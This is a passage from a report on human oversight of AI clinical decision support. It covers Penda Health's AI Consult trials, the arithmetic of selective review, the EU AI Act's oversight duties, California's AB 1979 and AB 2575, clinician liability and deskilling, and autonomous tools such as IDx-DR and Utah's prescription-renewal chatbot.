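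Some developers hope to use AI to reduce second readings. Guo and colleagues propose that cases skip review by a second pathologist when their tool is confident that the sample is malignant. Of 250 biopsies, 172 would have qualified, and the tool was right about all of them. That is encouraging, but the true error rate could still be as high as about 2%. The researchers also chose the cut-off score using the same patients they tested it on, which tends to make a tool look more accurate than it is. The cut-off needs testing on new patients before a hospital gives up its second readings.

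### Training and overrides

The trial in Pakistan shows that training alone is not an adequate safeguard. All the physicians had taken the course, so the trial could not measure whether the training helped. Staff still have to learn what the tool is for and where it fails. Practice on real examples of its errors seems more promising than a general course on AI, but the trials here did not compare the two.

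Overriding the tool should take no more effort than accepting its advice. In the data-annotation experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which had 2,784 participants, people corrected the AI less often when doing so took extra work. Those with a favourable attitude towards AI also corrected it less often. If a doctor using the kidney tool can order the test with one click but has to fill in a form to decline it, the form will lead to unnecessary tests.

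The hospital also needs to know why doctors override the tool, but asking for a reason adds work. A reasonable compromise is a short list that takes one click: "wrong data", "already tested", "patient declined", "does not fit the clinical picture", with an optional box for details. To avoid pushing doctors toward accepting the advice, the software can ask for an equally quick reason in a random sample of cases where they accept it. Doctors may hesitate to override the tool if they fear blame, so the hospital should say plainly that a reasoned override is part of the job.

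### A worked design: Penda Health

Penda Health runs primary-care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Clinical officers provide the care, seeing patients on their own much as nurse practitioners do. Penda's first decision support tool was a set of decision trees that gave reminders for common conditions. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) explains that these rules could not handle the variety of problems patients brought. Penda then tried an early tool based on a language model and had cases annotated to show how clinicians might have acted on its output. After that, it built the current version, AI Consult.

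AI Consult reverses the usual order of review. The clinician examines the patient and writes notes, which GPT-4o checks in the background at key points in the visit. WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes its three signals: green means it has found no problem, yellow means a minor concern that the clinician can click to read, and red means a critical one. In one visit, a yellow signal prompted a clinical officer to check the heart of a baby who seemed to have a cold. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect.

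The design puts several of the safeguards above into practice. Clinicians form a view first, the tool interrupts them only for serious problems, and they still make every decision. But the model cannot take into account a symptom that the clinician never wrote down, and a green signal may reassure a clinician who has missed something.

OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) reports the first large study, of 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. Clinicians with the copilot, AI Consult, made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. OpenAI makes the underlying model and was a partner in the study, so it had an interest in the outcome.

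The alerts did not work on their own. Sofi writes in *Kenya Study Shows AI Cut Medical Errors but Exposes Deeper Implementation Challenges* that clinicians at first ignored more than 35% of the critical alerts, so Penda's managers tracked the ignored alerts and coached staff. Heeding the alerts might have saved two patients who died during the study. In one of those cases, the clinician had ignored several red alerts. The median visit also took longer, at 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0, which would mean roughly 29 patients instead of 37 over eight hours of back-to-back appointments.

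*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026) reports a later, stricter trial that randomly assigned clinical officers, rather than individual patients, to work with or without the tool. This cluster-randomised design prevented the same officer from applying lessons from the AI to patients in the comparison group. Between April and July 2025, 103 officers saw 9,691 enrolled patients in 16 clinics. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included death and unresolved symptoms.

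Six Kenyan family physicians graded the clinicians' notes and judged the diagnoses and treatment plans better in the group that used the AI tool, WEMU reports. Patient outcomes showed no statistically significant difference, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. Treatment failure is rare in primary care, where many patients recover whatever the clinician does, and a co-author told WEMU that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

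A hospital that copies this design should therefore promise better decisions but not healthier patients. It should also copy the coaching, because neither study separated the effect of the software from the effect of the managers who followed up ignored alerts. Nor did either study test how many alerts a clinician can take in. Until someone does, a sensible limit is to interrupt clinicians only for serious problems they can act on during the visit, and to put everything else on a list.

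### Which cases to review

A hospital can use a simple calculation to decide whether staff should review every recommendation or concentrate on those most likely to be wrong.

Suppose a hospital's AI tool recommends 200 drug doses a day, and 8 of them (4%) are wrong. A pharmacist has 200 minutes to check them, or one minute each. At that speed she catches half of the errors, so she misses 4 wrong doses a day.

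Now suppose the software flags 40 recommendations as doubtful, for example because the patient's data are incomplete or a second model disagrees. The pharmacist checks only these and has five minutes for each. The 40 include 6 of the 8 errors, and with more time she catches 80% of them, on average 4.8 a day. The 1.2 she misses and the 2 errors that weren't flagged add up to 3.2 wrong doses a day, fewer than when she checked everything.

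The result depends on how well the flag picks out errors. If the 40 flagged recommendations include only 2 of the 8 errors, barely more than a random selection would include, she catches 1.6 errors and the other 6.4 get through.

| | Check all 200 | Check 40, good flag | Check 40, poor flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors among the checked cases | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Share of those errors caught | 50% | 80% | 80% |
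| Errors caught | 4 | 4.8 | 1.6 |
| Errors in cases nobody checks | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| **Errors that pass** | **4** | **3.2** | **6.4** |

Selective review is better only if:

share of errors flagged × share caught among flagged cases > share caught when checking everything

Here the flag must pick out more than 62.5% of the errors (0.5 ÷ 0.8), or more than 5 of the 8. A hospital can't tell whether it does from the flagged cases alone, because the errors the flag missed are in the other 160, so someone has to check a random sample of those thoroughly. Ten a day for 20 days gives 200 cases, which should contain about 2 or 3 errors if the flag is good and 7 or 8 if it is poor. Sampling also protects against a flag that works well at first and later stops.

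Errors also differ in seriousness, so the hospital should send every recommendation for the most dangerous drugs to review, whatever the flag says.

The kidney tool needs a different arrangement, because clinicians who check only the patients it flags will not find the ones it misses. They also have to review some unflagged patients, starting with those whose symptoms or history would have prompted a test before the tool was introduced.

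### What the AI Act requires

Two articles of the EU's AI Act deal with this review. Article 14 is mainly about how the maker designs a high-risk system, and Article 26 about what the hospital does with it. Both apply to medical devices from 2 August 2028.

Under Article 14, the maker must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The measures must suit the system's risks, its degree of autonomy and the setting. The maker can build them into the product or specify them for the hospital to carry out. They must enable the people in charge of oversight to:

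- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it is behaving abnormally;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure.

For the kidney tool, this could mean a visible warning when laboratory data stop arriving, a one-click override, and a switch that lets the department turn off all flags.

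Article 26 obliges the hospital, as the deployer, to follow the instructions for use and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Where the hospital controls the input data, it must ensure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the tool's purpose. It must also monitor the tool and keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months, unless another law requires otherwise. If it has reason to think using the tool as instructed may endanger people's health or safety, it must suspend use and inform the maker or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. After a serious incident, it must tell the maker immediately.

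These duties only partly fit the evidence. The Act requires that overseers can be aware of automation bias, but the physicians in Pakistan followed bad advice even after training in how to evaluate AI critically. The Act doesn't require the hospital to measure how many errors its reviewers catch. It also doesn't set a minimum time per case, although a hospital that gives a doctor ten seconds would struggle to show that she had the necessary support. Six months of logs may be too little for a slow disease, so a hospital that wants to know whether the kidney tool missed someone should keep its logs for several years, if privacy law allows.

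### Testing the review in use

The hospital should measure how well the review works from the day the tool goes live. Override rates are the easiest figures to collect, and a low rate can reveal that reviewers are approving recommendations without really checking them. If an audit shows that 4% of the dosing tool's recommendations are wrong and the pharmacist overrides 1%, she is catching at most a quarter of the errors. A high rate is harder to interpret, because it may mean that the tool is poor or that reviewers are rejecting good advice.

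A hospital can directly measure how well reviewers catch errors by inserting recommendations it knows to be wrong, called seeded errors, and counting how many they catch. Test records are the safest place to do this. If the hospital uses the live queue, a second person or a software block must stop every seeded recommendation before it can reach a patient. Staff should know that tests happen, but not when, and that the purpose is to check the system rather than punish individuals. The seeded errors should resemble the tool's real ones, including hard cases, or the results will overstate how many errors reviewers catch. Some tests should remove a correct warning to see whether anyone notices.

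Estimating how often reviewers catch errors takes more than a few tests. If they catch 25 of 50 seeded errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 64%. Suppose reviewers checking the dosing tool catch 32 of 50, or 64%, when the hospital had planned on 80%. If the flag picks out 6 of the 8 daily errors, 4.2 errors would pass each day, and selective review would be worse than checking everything.

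The hospital should also find out whether the doctor or the tool was right when they disagreed. A panel that doesn't know which answer came from the tool can examine a sample of accepted and overridden recommendations. This shows how often doctors reject bad advice and how often they reject good advice, the same distinction as in the dermatology study of citations. If a doctor overrides a kidney flag and declines the test, no result will show whether she was right, so the hospital has to follow those patients' later records or offer the test to some of them. Offering the test may count as research.

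A tool's performance can drift as patients, equipment or software change. At 10% prevalence, the kidney tool should flag about 17.5% of patients. If that share jumps to 30% in a week, the most likely cause is a change in the data, such as a laboratory switching units. A slower decline in performance shows up as a fall in the positive predictive value. With 300 confirmatory tests, a fall from 49% to 40% is unlikely to be due to chance. The hospital should also track these figures separately for each important group.

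After months of good advice from the tool, reviewers can stop checking it, so the hospital should repeat the seeded tests regularly and after every update.

### When to stop the tool

The hospital should decide before the tool is put into use which readings will require stopping it and who has the authority to do so. Otherwise the decision will fall to people who have come to depend on the tool, at a time when turning it off is inconvenient.

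| Reading | Response |
|---|---|
| The tool may have contributed to serious harm | Stop at once, keep the logs and inform the maker and any authority the law names |
| Many inputs are missing, or arrive in the wrong unit or format | Stop at once and restart only after testing the corrected data |
| The model or threshold has changed without notice | Stop until the hospital has checked the new version |
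| Reviewers catch too few seeded errors for the plan to work | Stop, or return to a fuller review, until a new test succeeds |
| Accuracy falls below the agreed level in an important group | Stop for that group and check the others |
| The override rate rises sharply or falls almost to zero | Investigate within days, and stop if the cause is one of the faults above |

Small samples make some of these readings uncertain. If the hospital waits for statistical proof that the tool has become unsafe, patients bear the risk in the meantime. The hospital should therefore keep a dosing tool for dangerous drugs on only while the evidence shows that the review is working. More doubt is acceptable for the kidney tool, because a wrong flag leads to an unneeded test and doctors can still order tests without the tool.

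Stopping the tool is safe only if staff can manage without it. The hospital should write down how they will work while it is off and rehearse this at least once, with enough people on duty to do its work by hand.

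## The clinician as final decision-maker

Most plans for AI decision support give a clinician the final say. Nearly all nurses, hospitals and doctors' associations support this, but they disagree about what a hospital must do to put it into practice and who should be held accountable for a wrong decision.

### What final authority requires

Suppose the kidney tool flags a patient for a test and the doctor disagrees. The software must let the doctor decline the test, and hospital policy must not require her to order it. She needs information about the tool and this flag, time to open the patient's record, and enough skill to judge kidney function without help. She also needs protection from retaliation, because her authority means little if her manager counts overrides against her.

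If any one of these conditions is missing, the others are not enough. A temporary doctor who hopes the hospital will hire her again may follow a flag she doubts. A senior consultant without that worry may do the same if she has 200 flags to clear in a morning.

The oversight duties in Article 26 of the EU's AI Act cover some of these conditions, but not protection from reprisal. Several US states have made clear that clinicians keep their independent judgment when they use AI, according to National Law Review's *AI in Psychotherapy* (2026). Legislators rewrote the central rule of California's law, AB 1979, several times in 2026, and each version would have required something different of hospitals.

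### How AB 1979 changed

Assembly member Mia Bonta introduced the bill in February 2026, and the California Nurses Association, a union, sponsored it. In her statement in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1979 (Bonta)* (2026), she cites the experiment in which a biased model misled clinicians and concludes that a human in the loop is "not a panacea". The experiment is awkward evidence for a bill that relies on clinicians' judgment, because the clinicians in it were free to reject the model's advice.

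The earliest version banned health facilities and practices from using AI to perform activities that require a licensed professional's judgment. A fact sheet from National Nurses United, the sponsor's national union, lists assessments, diagnoses and patient hand-offs among those activities. The California Hospital Association replied that the ban would affect nearly every health care interaction, including predictive alerts already built into electronic records.

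By 9 April the bill instead banned AI that would "replace" professional judgment. The California Medical Association objected that this would still effectively prohibit tools that a physician directly supervised. That reading seems too broad, because a supervised tool need not replace anyone's judgment. But the draft covered hand-off notes and other documentation that requires expertise, so a doctor could not be sure whether it allowed her to let software draft such a note.

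The 23 April version required a hospital or practice to ensure that no clinical decision was "based solely" on a tool's output, and that a professional exercised independent judgment when reviewing and approving a decision based on that output. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) notes that each violation would have counted as unfair competition, with a civil penalty of up to $2,500.

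Hospitals objected most to the word "ensure" in the bill. Farouk (2026), in *AB 1979 (Bonta)*, a letter for the California Hospital Association, argued that the bill made the institution responsible for something only the individual practitioner can do. He is right that a hospital cannot make a doctor exercise judgment. But it decides how many cases she gets, how long she has and what appears on her screen, and it can fairly be held responsible for those decisions.

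The bill's final wording comes close to that division. Legislators had deleted the "based solely" rule by 2 July, according to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026). The revised bill requires a hospital or practice to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that a licensed professional "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment" when a tool's output informs care. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 30 September, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

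The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026), also bans AI from independently performing any clinical function that the law reserves for a licensed person, and from directing unlicensed staff in performing one. It exempts reminders and other communication or documentation that involves no professional judgment.

The statute requires only that the provider keep the ability to exercise judgment, not that she use it in each case. Some accounts make the law sound stricter. KALW's *This bill could put limits on AI in healthcare* (2026) reported that a doctor or nurse would need to have the final say, and Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026) describes a duty to ensure that the provider "exercises" judgment.

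### A practice that signs off in batches

A practice might collect the kidney tool's flags during the day. At six o'clock, one doctor opens a list of 60 patients and clicks "order all tests". She spends five minutes on the list, an average of five seconds per patient.

| Wording | What the practice would have to do | The batch of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| March: no AI for activities that require professional judgment | Stop using tools that assess patients | Probably unlawful, as careful review of each flag might also be |
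| 9 April: no AI that replaces professional judgment | Show that the doctor's judgment still decided | Probably unlawful |
| 23 April: no decision based solely on an output, and judgment exercised on review | Have another basis for each order, and a doctor's judgment on it | Unlawful unless she considered each patient |
| Signed law: reasonable steps so that the ability to judge is retained | Give the doctor the time, information and freedom to refuse | Depends on the working conditions |

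By itself, the "based solely" rule would have been easy to satisfy, because a doctor who glanced at each patient's age could claim a second basis for the order. The duty to exercise judgment would have ruled that out, but the practice would then have needed evidence of her reasoning about 60 patients.

Under the signed law, spending five minutes on the list could be lawful in one practice and unlawful in another. If the practice sets aside an hour and the doctor rushes, the practice has probably taken reasonable steps, but she may still have failed in her own duty to meet the standard of care, which the Medical Board describes as the skill and care of reasonably careful physicians in similar circumstances. If the practice allows only five minutes, it is hard to see how she keeps the ability to judge. A licensing board might also argue that her click was a formality and that the tool had performed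 the clinical function independently. No court has tested these readings, because the law is not yet in force.

Batch approval can be careful if the practice shows each patient's main results beside the name, sets aside patients with missing data for separate review, and allows a minute for each of the rest. Requiring a full review of every trivial output can also lead to carelessness, because people who must approve everything may soon stop reading what they approve. Opponents of SB 903, a Californian bill on AI in psychotherapy that Newsom vetoed, complained that it would make clinicians repeatedly sign off on routine AI activity.

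The law's weak point is enforcement. Its main duty falls on hospitals and practices, and the July draft subjected licensed hospitals and clinics to penalties under their own licensing rules. The signed version dropped those penalties, so it has no specific penalty for a hospital that breaches the law by overloading its doctors. Physicians who violate the law come under the state's medical boards, and licensing boards can seek injunctions against unlicensed practice. Other existing remedies remain available.

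California also addressed clinicians' need for information in SB 503, which Newsom signed in the same session and which takes effect on the same day. According to Holland & Knight, developers must give health care providers a statement of a tool's intended uses and foreseeable risks, along with documentation on training data, performance and bias. This restores, under state law, some of the information that the federal source attributes used to provide.

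### The vetoed right to override

A companion bill, AB 2575, dealt with retaliation and blame. Assembly member Liz Ortega, the bill's author, said in Capitol Weekly's *AB 2575* that health workers were in a "double bind" because they are blamed if they follow a wrong output and risk retaliation if they override it.

An early draft of California's AB 2575 required hospitals to give everyone who used a tool a written notice about it. The notice had to say that a worker providing direct care could override the output if, in her professional judgment, the standard of care or the law required it. The June text in California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2575* (2026) replaced the notice with information on request. The final version, summarised in CalMatters' *AB 2575* (2026), left out both the notice and the information on request but kept two protections.

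The bill would have prohibited employers from retaliating against a worker solely because she had overridden a tool or relied on it. It would also have barred developers and hospitals from arguing that a clinician's failure to override the tool was a "superseding cause", meaning a later event that relieves the earlier wrongdoer of all liability. Under the June text, they could still have argued that the clinician shared the fault.

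That second protection would have filled a gap in California law. The state already bars defendants from arguing that AI caused the harm autonomously, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. But a developer can still try to put the whole blame on the person who did not stop the AI.

David Simon of the California Hospital Association told Capitol Weekly that the bill would shield clinicians from remedial action if they harmed a patient by overriding a tool. A committee of the California Board of Behavioral Sciences raised a similar worry in April. Legislators then added that the bill did not change a worker's duty to meet the standard of care. This answers much of the objection, since a hospital could still discipline a clinician for a careless override.

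Newsom vetoed the bill on 30 September. According to Holland & Knight, he considered the "solely based on" standard of proof impractical and thought the labor commissioner, who would have handled complaints, lacked the medical expertise to judge standards of care. He praised the bill's aims and urged the Legislature to return to them.

The first reason is sound, because employers rarely have only one reason for a dismissal, and a hospital that disliked overrides could also cite a nurse's lateness. But this supports using a different test. A new bill could adopt the one in California's whistleblower law, which is whether protected conduct was a "contributing factor" in the employer's action. The commissioner could also consult the licensing boards on clinical questions. Neither reason concerns the limit on blaming clinicians, which the Legislature could pass separately.

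From 1 July 2027, another new law, SB 947, will give staff partial protection by prohibiting employers from disciplining or dismissing them based on software output alone. A hospital that used software to score nurses by their override rates would need other evidence before disciplining or dismissing them. Hospitals can go further in their own policies by having clinical peers, rather than line managers, review disputed overrides.

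### Where the professions stand

The California Nurses Association sponsored AB 1979 and co-sponsored AB 2575. In National Nurses United's *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills*, the association's president, Sandy Reding, calls nurses "the last line of defense" and accuses employers of wanting machines to overrule them. Hospital nurses are usually employees, so a right to reject an AI tool's advice is also a right to resist their employer.

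Hospitals say that clinicians already "retain full decision-making authority at all times", but the hospitals resisted any duty to prove it. The California Hospital Association became neutral on AB 1979 after legislators amended it, according to its *Bill Tracker* (2026), but it opposed AB 2575 to the end.

Physicians' groups were mainly concerned with their freedom to use the tools. The California Medical Association opposed the April version of AB 1979. In August, the Medical Board of California no longer listed the association as an opponent, but it still listed the California Radiological Society, which was asking for amendments. The medical association also opposed AB 2575, even though the bill offered clinicians protection. The American Medical Association's survey found that physicians do want clarity about blame.

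### Liability in both directions

A doctor can face a negligence claim whether she follows an AI tool's advice or rejects it. If the tool warns of kidney disease, she declines the confirmatory test, and the patient turns out to have the disease, the patient's lawyer will ask why she ignored the warning. If she accepts a recommendation for too high a drug dose, the lawyer will ask why she trusted a machine. The legal test is whether she took reasonable care, so neither agreeing nor disagreeing with the tool determines whether she was negligent. But the tool leaves a record of its advice, which the lawyer can use in hindsight.

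Medical Protection, a British not-for-profit organisation that supports doctors facing claims, published a paper in 2026 calling for law reform. Phillips (2026), in *Doctors, Bots And The Buck*, quotes its warning that doctors could become the "liability sink", meaning they take the blame for a system they have little control over. Medical Protection represents doctors, who would benefit from reform, but its argument is convincing when a hospital chose the tool, set the pace of work and did not usefully explain the tool's limits to the doctor. It is weaker when the doctor ignored a clear warning on the screen.

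The organisation also points to a gap in the law of England and Wales. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers liable for defective products without proof of negligence, but courts have held that software is not a "product" under the Act. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, addressed this in its 2026 consultation draft on AI harms. Phillips reports its view that the Act would apply to AI built into a physical product, such as a smart fridge, but essentially not to standalone AI. A patient harmed by standalone AI would therefore usually have to prove negligence. The taskforce planned to release its final statement in July, and anyone who relies on its analysis should use that version. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, by contrast, treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after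 9 December 2026.

The taskforce also sees an advantage in negligence law, because a court can examine everyone involved and ask who owed the patient a duty, what standard applied, and whether a breach caused the harm. Phillips thinks a court could therefore divide the blame between a hospital that deployed a tool irresponsibly and a maker that exaggerated its accuracy. But she notes the lack of case law on medical AI, which leaves doctors, hospitals and makers unsure what standard they must meet. Courts consider professional bodies' guidance when they set that standard, so these bodies could reduce the uncertainty by stating what checks a reasonable doctor makes before accepting an output.

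### How jurors might judge

Two American experiments suggest how people outside medicine judge these cases. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked 2,000 adults to judge a doctor who had received an AI recommendation on a drug dose and whose patient was then harmed. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants judged doctors who followed it more favourably than doctors who rejected it. When it had recommended unusual care, participants did not similarly favour doctors who rejected it and gave standard care.

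In one scenario from *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues, 2025), a radiologist missed a brain bleed, and participants decided whether he had met his duty of care. About 56% decided he had not when no AI was involved, compared with about 73% when an AI had found the bleed. When the AI had missed it too, 50% decided he had not, but the difference from 56% was not statistically significant.

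When participants also learned how often the AI's positive findings were false, the share who sided with the patient when the AI had found the bleed fell from about 73% to 49%. In a scenario about a missed cancer, the fall was small and not statistically significant. If a hospital knows its tool's positive predictive value, that figure may therefore help a doctor explain a reasonable decision to override the tool.

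Participants in both experiments read short summaries and decided alone, whereas real jurors hear experts and deliberate. Even so, the results suggest that a doctor who worries about a lawsuit may feel safer agreeing with the tool, particularly when it recommends standard care or reports an abnormality. Fear of liability can then add to automation bias.

### What to record in the notes

Good notes show how the doctor reached her decision, which helps the next clinician as well as a court. The software should automatically save the output as she saw it, the time, the software version, and the data behind the recommendation, because it may be impossible to reproduce the output after an update. The hospital should keep these records for at least as long as a patient can bring a claim.

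The doctor should add what the software cannot know: what she found, what she decided and why, and what the patient wanted. One or two sentences will usually do, as in these invented entries:

> Kidney flag not followed. The creatinine of 1.6 belongs to another patient; laboratory informed. Her own result last month was 0.9. No symptoms.

> Kidney flag followed. Creatinine has risen on two tests six months apart, and I checked both reports. Patient agrees to the confirmatory test.

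An automatic line such as "AI output reviewed, independent judgment exercised" is very weak evidence that a doctor did either. Software can insert it into 60 records at once, and the log may show that the doctor spent five seconds on each. If she approves flags in a batch, she should say so in the notes and give the rule she applied, such as "ordered for all patients with two raised results". She should not rewrite her reasons after learning the outcome, though she can add a dated correction.

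Doctors don't need to make a note about every patient the AI tool doesn't flag. But they should make one if they relied on the absence of a flag to rule something out, or if they ordered a test anyway because of the patient's symptoms.

### When AI does better alone

Several trials cast doubt on a premise of the case for final authority, that a clinician's judgment improves the decision. In 2024, Goh and colleagues gave 50 US physicians written cases to diagnose, with or without GPT-4. Median scores were 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who worked without it.

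In a second trial by Goh and colleagues, in 2025, 92 physicians answered questions about managing patients' care. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it, but about the same as GPT-4 alone, and they spent roughly two minutes longer on each case. Bokov and colleagues report that physicians working with AI in the 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues were also not found to do better than the AI alone. They also cite systematic reviews from 2026, which found that clinicians with language models outperform clinicians without them on average, although the effects vary and many of the studies are at risk of bias. The trials therefore support giving clinicians AI, but not necessarily having them make the final decision.

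A simple calculation shows how a clinician's last word can reduce accuracy. Suppose a tool is right in 900 of 1,000 cases. The clinician corrects 30% of its 100 errors, which gains 30 right answers, but she also wrongly rejects 5% of its 900 correct outputs, which loses 45. The final decisions are right in 885 cases, 15 fewer than if she had accepted everything. In general, her authority improves accuracy only if:

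share of wrong outputs corrected × tool's error rate > share of right outputs rejected × tool's accuracy

If the tool were right in only 700 cases, the same clinician would correct 90 errors and introduce 35. Her review therefore helps when the tool is mediocre but can do harm when it is excellent. GPT-4 is several generations old, so newer models may strengthen the objection. However, the calculation gives every error equal weight, and a clinician who catches the few lethal ones may be worth having even if she lowers overall accuracy.

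Defenders of the clinician's final authority reply that written cases differ from practice because someone has already examined the patient, asked the right questions and chosen which findings to write down. Bokov and colleagues cite a test by Hager and colleagues that used 2,400 real-world cases and covered gathering information, interpreting laboratory results and following guidelines as well as diagnosis. The results suggested that high diagnostic accuracy does not guarantee adequate performance across the whole process. This is a good reason not to remove clinicians based on the trials so far, but better trials in real clinics could overturn it.

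Clinicians have a role in matters of values and consent that accuracy scores do not measure. Two patients with the same kidney disease may reasonably choose different treatments because one fears dialysis more than an earlier death. Someone has to learn what each patient wants and help her decide, though the authority to decide belongs to the patient. The need for this help is a reason to have a conversation with a clinician, but it doesn't show that the clinician should be able to overrule a more accurate diagnosis.

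Another reason to leave the final decision to a clinician is accountability. A licensed doctor can explain herself to the patient, and her board can discipline her. This is valuable only if she controlled the decision. Otherwise, she becomes the "liability sink" that Medical Protection describes, held responsible for a decision she didn't control. The law can also hold hospitals and the makers of AI tools accountable without treating her as if she made every decision.

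Rare failures may be the best reason to keep a clinician involved. A trial with a few dozen cases provides almost no information about an error that occurs once in 1,000. Even 300 cases without a dangerous mistake would be consistent with a true rate of about 1%. But clinicians help only with failures they can recognise, and the experts in the lung pathology study missed most of the tool's errors. Clinicians are more likely to notice a misfiled result, or a patient who looks far sicker than her data suggest.

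These replies justify giving clinicians final authority over most decisions that depend on examining a patient or learning what she wants. They are weaker for a narrow, repetitive task in which a hospital can check thousands of outputs against known outcomes. For such a task, the hospital should measure how many errors its clinicians correct and how many they introduce. If they introduce more than they correct, the hospital should be ready to limit overrides to specified reasons.

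### Loss of skill

A rule that relies on clinicians' judgment depends on their skill, which using AI may erode. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four centres in Poland that had introduced software to highlight possible growths during colonoscopy. They compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those they performed without it in the three months after.

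Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 1.6 to 10.5) is large, and the doctors were experienced, each having performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study was observational, so it doesn't prove that AI caused the drop. Doctors may have used the software more for some kinds of patients than others, and workloads may have changed. The study also covers only one task at four centres. But the result is worrying because the doctors were working without the tool, as clinicians must when it fails or the hospital switches it off.

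AB 1979 does not mention loss of skill, but a doctor who can no longer judge a case unaided has arguably lost "the ability to exercise independent professional judgment". A careful hospital could therefore treat maintaining doctors' skills as one of its reasonable steps. It could measure each doctor's unaided performance before introducing a tool and at regular intervals afterwards. Trainees could learn to do a task unaided before using the tool for it.

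If the tool helps patients, some would miss that benefit when doctors practise without it. Radiologists and pathologists can avoid this by practising on old images with known answers. Colonoscopy is harder to practise this way, but the software could run with its alerts hidden and then, before the scope is removed, show the doctor anything it flagged that she did not. If unaided performance keeps falling despite such practice, the hospital should stop counting the doctor's review as protection against the tool's mistakes.

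## Decisions taken without a clinician's review

When a tool is autonomous, something other than a clinician's review has to catch its errors. The most dangerous errors are in outputs that nobody else will check. If a screening tool refers a healthy person to a specialist, the specialist will probably find the mistake, but someone wrongly told that all is well goes home without seeing a specialist. The equivalent errors in other uses are wrongly approving a repeat prescription and wrongly denying insurance coverage.

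### Screening for diabetic eye disease

Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, before the patient notices anything. IDx-DR, which Digital Diagnostics now sells as LumineticsCore, looks for this damage (diabetic retinopathy) in photographs taken by clinic staff. In 2018 it became the first autonomous diagnostic AI system authorised by FDA.

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no history of retinopathy at primary care clinics. Staff new to retinal photography took the pictures after brief training, and the software gave a result without an eye doctor's involvement. Certified photographers separately took more detailed images, which a specialist reading centre in Wisconsin graded. The researchers had fixed the software and its targets before the trial.

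Among the 819 participants with complete results, sensitivity was 87.2% against a target of 85%, and specificity was 90.7% against a target of 82.5%. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity was 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could be below the target. Abràmoff founded the company, but the outside graders and fixed targets left little opportunity to choose favourable results.

About 24% of participants had more than mild retinopathy. At that prevalence, roughly 1 in 24 people with a negative result would have it. In a clinic where 5% of patients have it, fewer than 1 in 100 people with a negative result would, but about two-thirds of referrals would be false positives. That is tolerable because a false positive leads to an eye examination, not to treatment.

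The device gives one of two results: the patient has more than mild retinopathy and should see an eye specialist, or she does not and should return in 12 months. If the photographs are too poor, it gives no result, and staff must retake them or refer her. It does not screen for glaucoma or recommend treatment. The FDA limited it to adults aged 22 or over without a previous diagnosis of retinopathy. Patients who are pregnant, have blurred vision or floaters, or have had certain eye treatments need to see an eye doctor instead.

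Digital Diagnostics accepts liability for the device's errors when clinics use it as intended, and it carries malpractice insurance. Under the American Medical Association's policy, all developers of autonomous AI should do the same. Clinics still have to choose suitable patients and follow up on referrals.

Results since the trial depend partly on how disease is defined. In a 2018 Dutch study, van der Heijden and colleagues found a sensitivity of 91% on one grading scale and 68% on another. The device can also reach people who would otherwise go unscreened. In 2024, Wolf and colleagues reported a randomised trial of 164 people aged 8 to 21, all below the FDA's minimum age for the device. Everyone offered the AI examination completed it, compared with 22% of those referred to an eye doctor in the usual way. But 9 of the 25 people with an abnormal AI result did not then see an eye doctor.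 A clinic that buys the device therefore needs someone to book these appointments and follow up with patients who miss them.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

Doctronic, a telehealth company, has an AI chatbot that can renew prescriptions in Utah. State law reserves this task for licensed prescribers, but Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can waive rules for a limited time to test a product. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title, sets out the terms. According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), federal law technically rules out AI prescribing too, but FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene.

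The chatbot may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it cannot start a drug or change a dose. The patient proves her identity, photographs the bottle or label, and answers questions about side effects, other medicines and recent illness. The software also checks Surescripts, a network that holds records of dispensed drugs. The list of about 190 eligible drugs covers common conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, and excludes controlled substances and injections.

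The agreement reduces the doctors' role in three phases. They review renewals for the first 250 patients before the pharmacy receives them, and for the next 1,000 patients afterwards. From then on, they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. The state later tightened the first phase by requiring 250 prescriptions for each group of drugs and the office's approval to move to the second phase. This is an improvement, because a good record with cholesterol drugs shows little about how well renewals work for blood thinners.

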